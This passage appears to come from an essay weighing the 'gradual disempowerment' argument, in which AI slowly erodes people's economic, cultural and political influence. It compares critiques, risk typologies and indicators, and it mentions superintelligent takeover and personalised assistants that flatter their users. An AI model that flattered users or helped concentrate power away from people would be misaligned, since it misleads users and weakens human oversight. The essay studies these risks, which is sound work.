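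If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy what they need again, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes, while they would depend on its payments. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares this kind of remedy to a shell game, because each expert expects some other system to protect people without noticing that AI is weakening that system too. This is a good objection to treating redistribution as a complete solution, but in a democracy, millions of voters who relied on the payments would have a strong reason to defend them.

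Even if all four premises are true, much more would have to happen for lost influence to lead to extinction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, accepts one important step. Culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and this limit would disappear if AI made human work obsolete. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Still, removing the limit does not mean that culture would exceed it. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy. This would threaten people's survival only if they had already lost their wages and the protection of their votes and property rights.

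### Resistance and the "social singularity"

People in these scenarios put up little effective resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this a major flaw. He argues that all the feedback in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and in another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes the danger worse. Neither scenario, he says, includes feedback in which harm provokes opposition that then limits the harm.

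Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to create similar conflicts between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. The results may differ between the United States, the European Union and China, which have different laws and institutions. Some people may also become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent being guided by a machine.

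Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI would transform the world, perhaps by rapidly improving itself. He argues that expecting this threshold could change society before AI reaches it. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will end in disaster could lead people to stop its development, so forecasting disempowerment might help prevent it.

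Jedlička's criticism is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolutions as existing checks on power, and they propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight. They also explain that these might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a state with AI-run police and surveillance could suppress unrest before it spread. They would probably reply that the Luddites did not stop mechanization. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen those in power. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

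Events in 2026 support his prediction that people will resist, and already contradict any scenario in which society merely looks on. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A Los Angeles jury, 47 American states and the European Commission also acted against large platforms that year.

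It is less clear whether the resistance is strong enough. Meta settled almost three years after the first of these states sued, and the American administration has pressed the European Union to enforce its platform law less strictly. The letter also fits Critch's account in one respect, because employees of competing companies asked for an international effort, as one would expect if no company could slow down alone without falling behind.

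### Sudden collapse and seven slower failures

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, several problems make one another harder to solve. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

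In Kasirzadeh's account society visibly breaks down, whereas the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* could have low crime, efficient public services and rapid growth while its people lost influence. A series of blackouts and bank failures would therefore support Kasirzadeh's account but be little evidence of whether institutions can run smoothly without people. Her diagram of rising risk trends towards greater fragility overall but includes temporary recoveries, so Jedlička is not quite right that she allows only for things to get worse.

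In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues look for the points at which institutions might fail. They treat government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions decide, and citizens respond to the results. The seven failures they describe interrupt this loop in different places.

| Failure | What happens | Would better alignment prevent it? |
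|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, and public debate loses variety | Current alignment methods contribute to it |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants agree with their users and harden their views | Partly, if training stops rewarding flattery |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments and appeals overwhelm officials | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than people can check it | Only the most blatant deception |
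| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reliably reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Partly |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | No, it can result from alignment working as intended |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | No |

Power concentration is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but most of the other failures could happen while people still do most of the work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven failures are already visible to varying degrees. Some of their examples show only that an institution is vulnerable. After the 2020 election, for instance, activists swamped officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, with public records requests without needing advanced AI. A clearer case came in January 2024, when automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice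 reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them not to vote in the primary. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took a multistate investigation.

Bureaucratic congestion partly supports Critch against Christiano. If a million people each ask an aligned assistant to write an honest letter to the same agency, every assistant does what its user wants, but the agency still cannot read them all. But this is far from a loss of human control, because the agency can change how it consults the public.

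Taiwan did so in 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media. It brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and within a year such advertisements had fallen by 94 per cent, though other causes may have contributed. AI helped an institution respond to a harm that AI had made worse. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cautions that although parts of this approach work in carefully designed settings, nobody has yet established that they work reliably in general use.

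### Signs that would support or weaken the argument

Prosperity is poor evidence against the gradual disempowerment argument, because those who make it expect growth, cheap goods and perhaps rising wages for a while. Job losses alone wouldn't do much to support the argument either, since people may find other work or keep their influence as voters and owners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws are becoming. These figures would measure how much people delegate, but not whether they could take the decisions back. The questions below would test the argument more directly.

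| Question | Supports the argument | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can firms that keep human checks compete? | They lose ground in one industry after another | They keep their customers |
| Can people take decisions back from AI? | They no longer have the skills, or rivals gain too much | Firms and governments do so at a bearable cost |
| Do governments that rely less on taxing wages still answer to voters? | Elections affect policy less than before | Voters defend their rights and services as successfully as before |
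| Do strict rules survive competition between countries? | Countries relax them to attract companies | Companies comply, or other countries copy the rules |
| Do economy, culture and state correct each other? | AI companies' profits buy weaker laws and favourable coverage | Courts, voters and the press limit the companies' power |

Institutions could start testing now whether people can take decisions back from AI. A bank could have its staff approve loans without AI for one week each year, and record how long decisions take, how many mistakes they make and how many customers go elsewhere. If these results worsen year after year even though the staff keep practising, the bank is losing its ability to manage without AI, and it would know this while it could still hire and train people.
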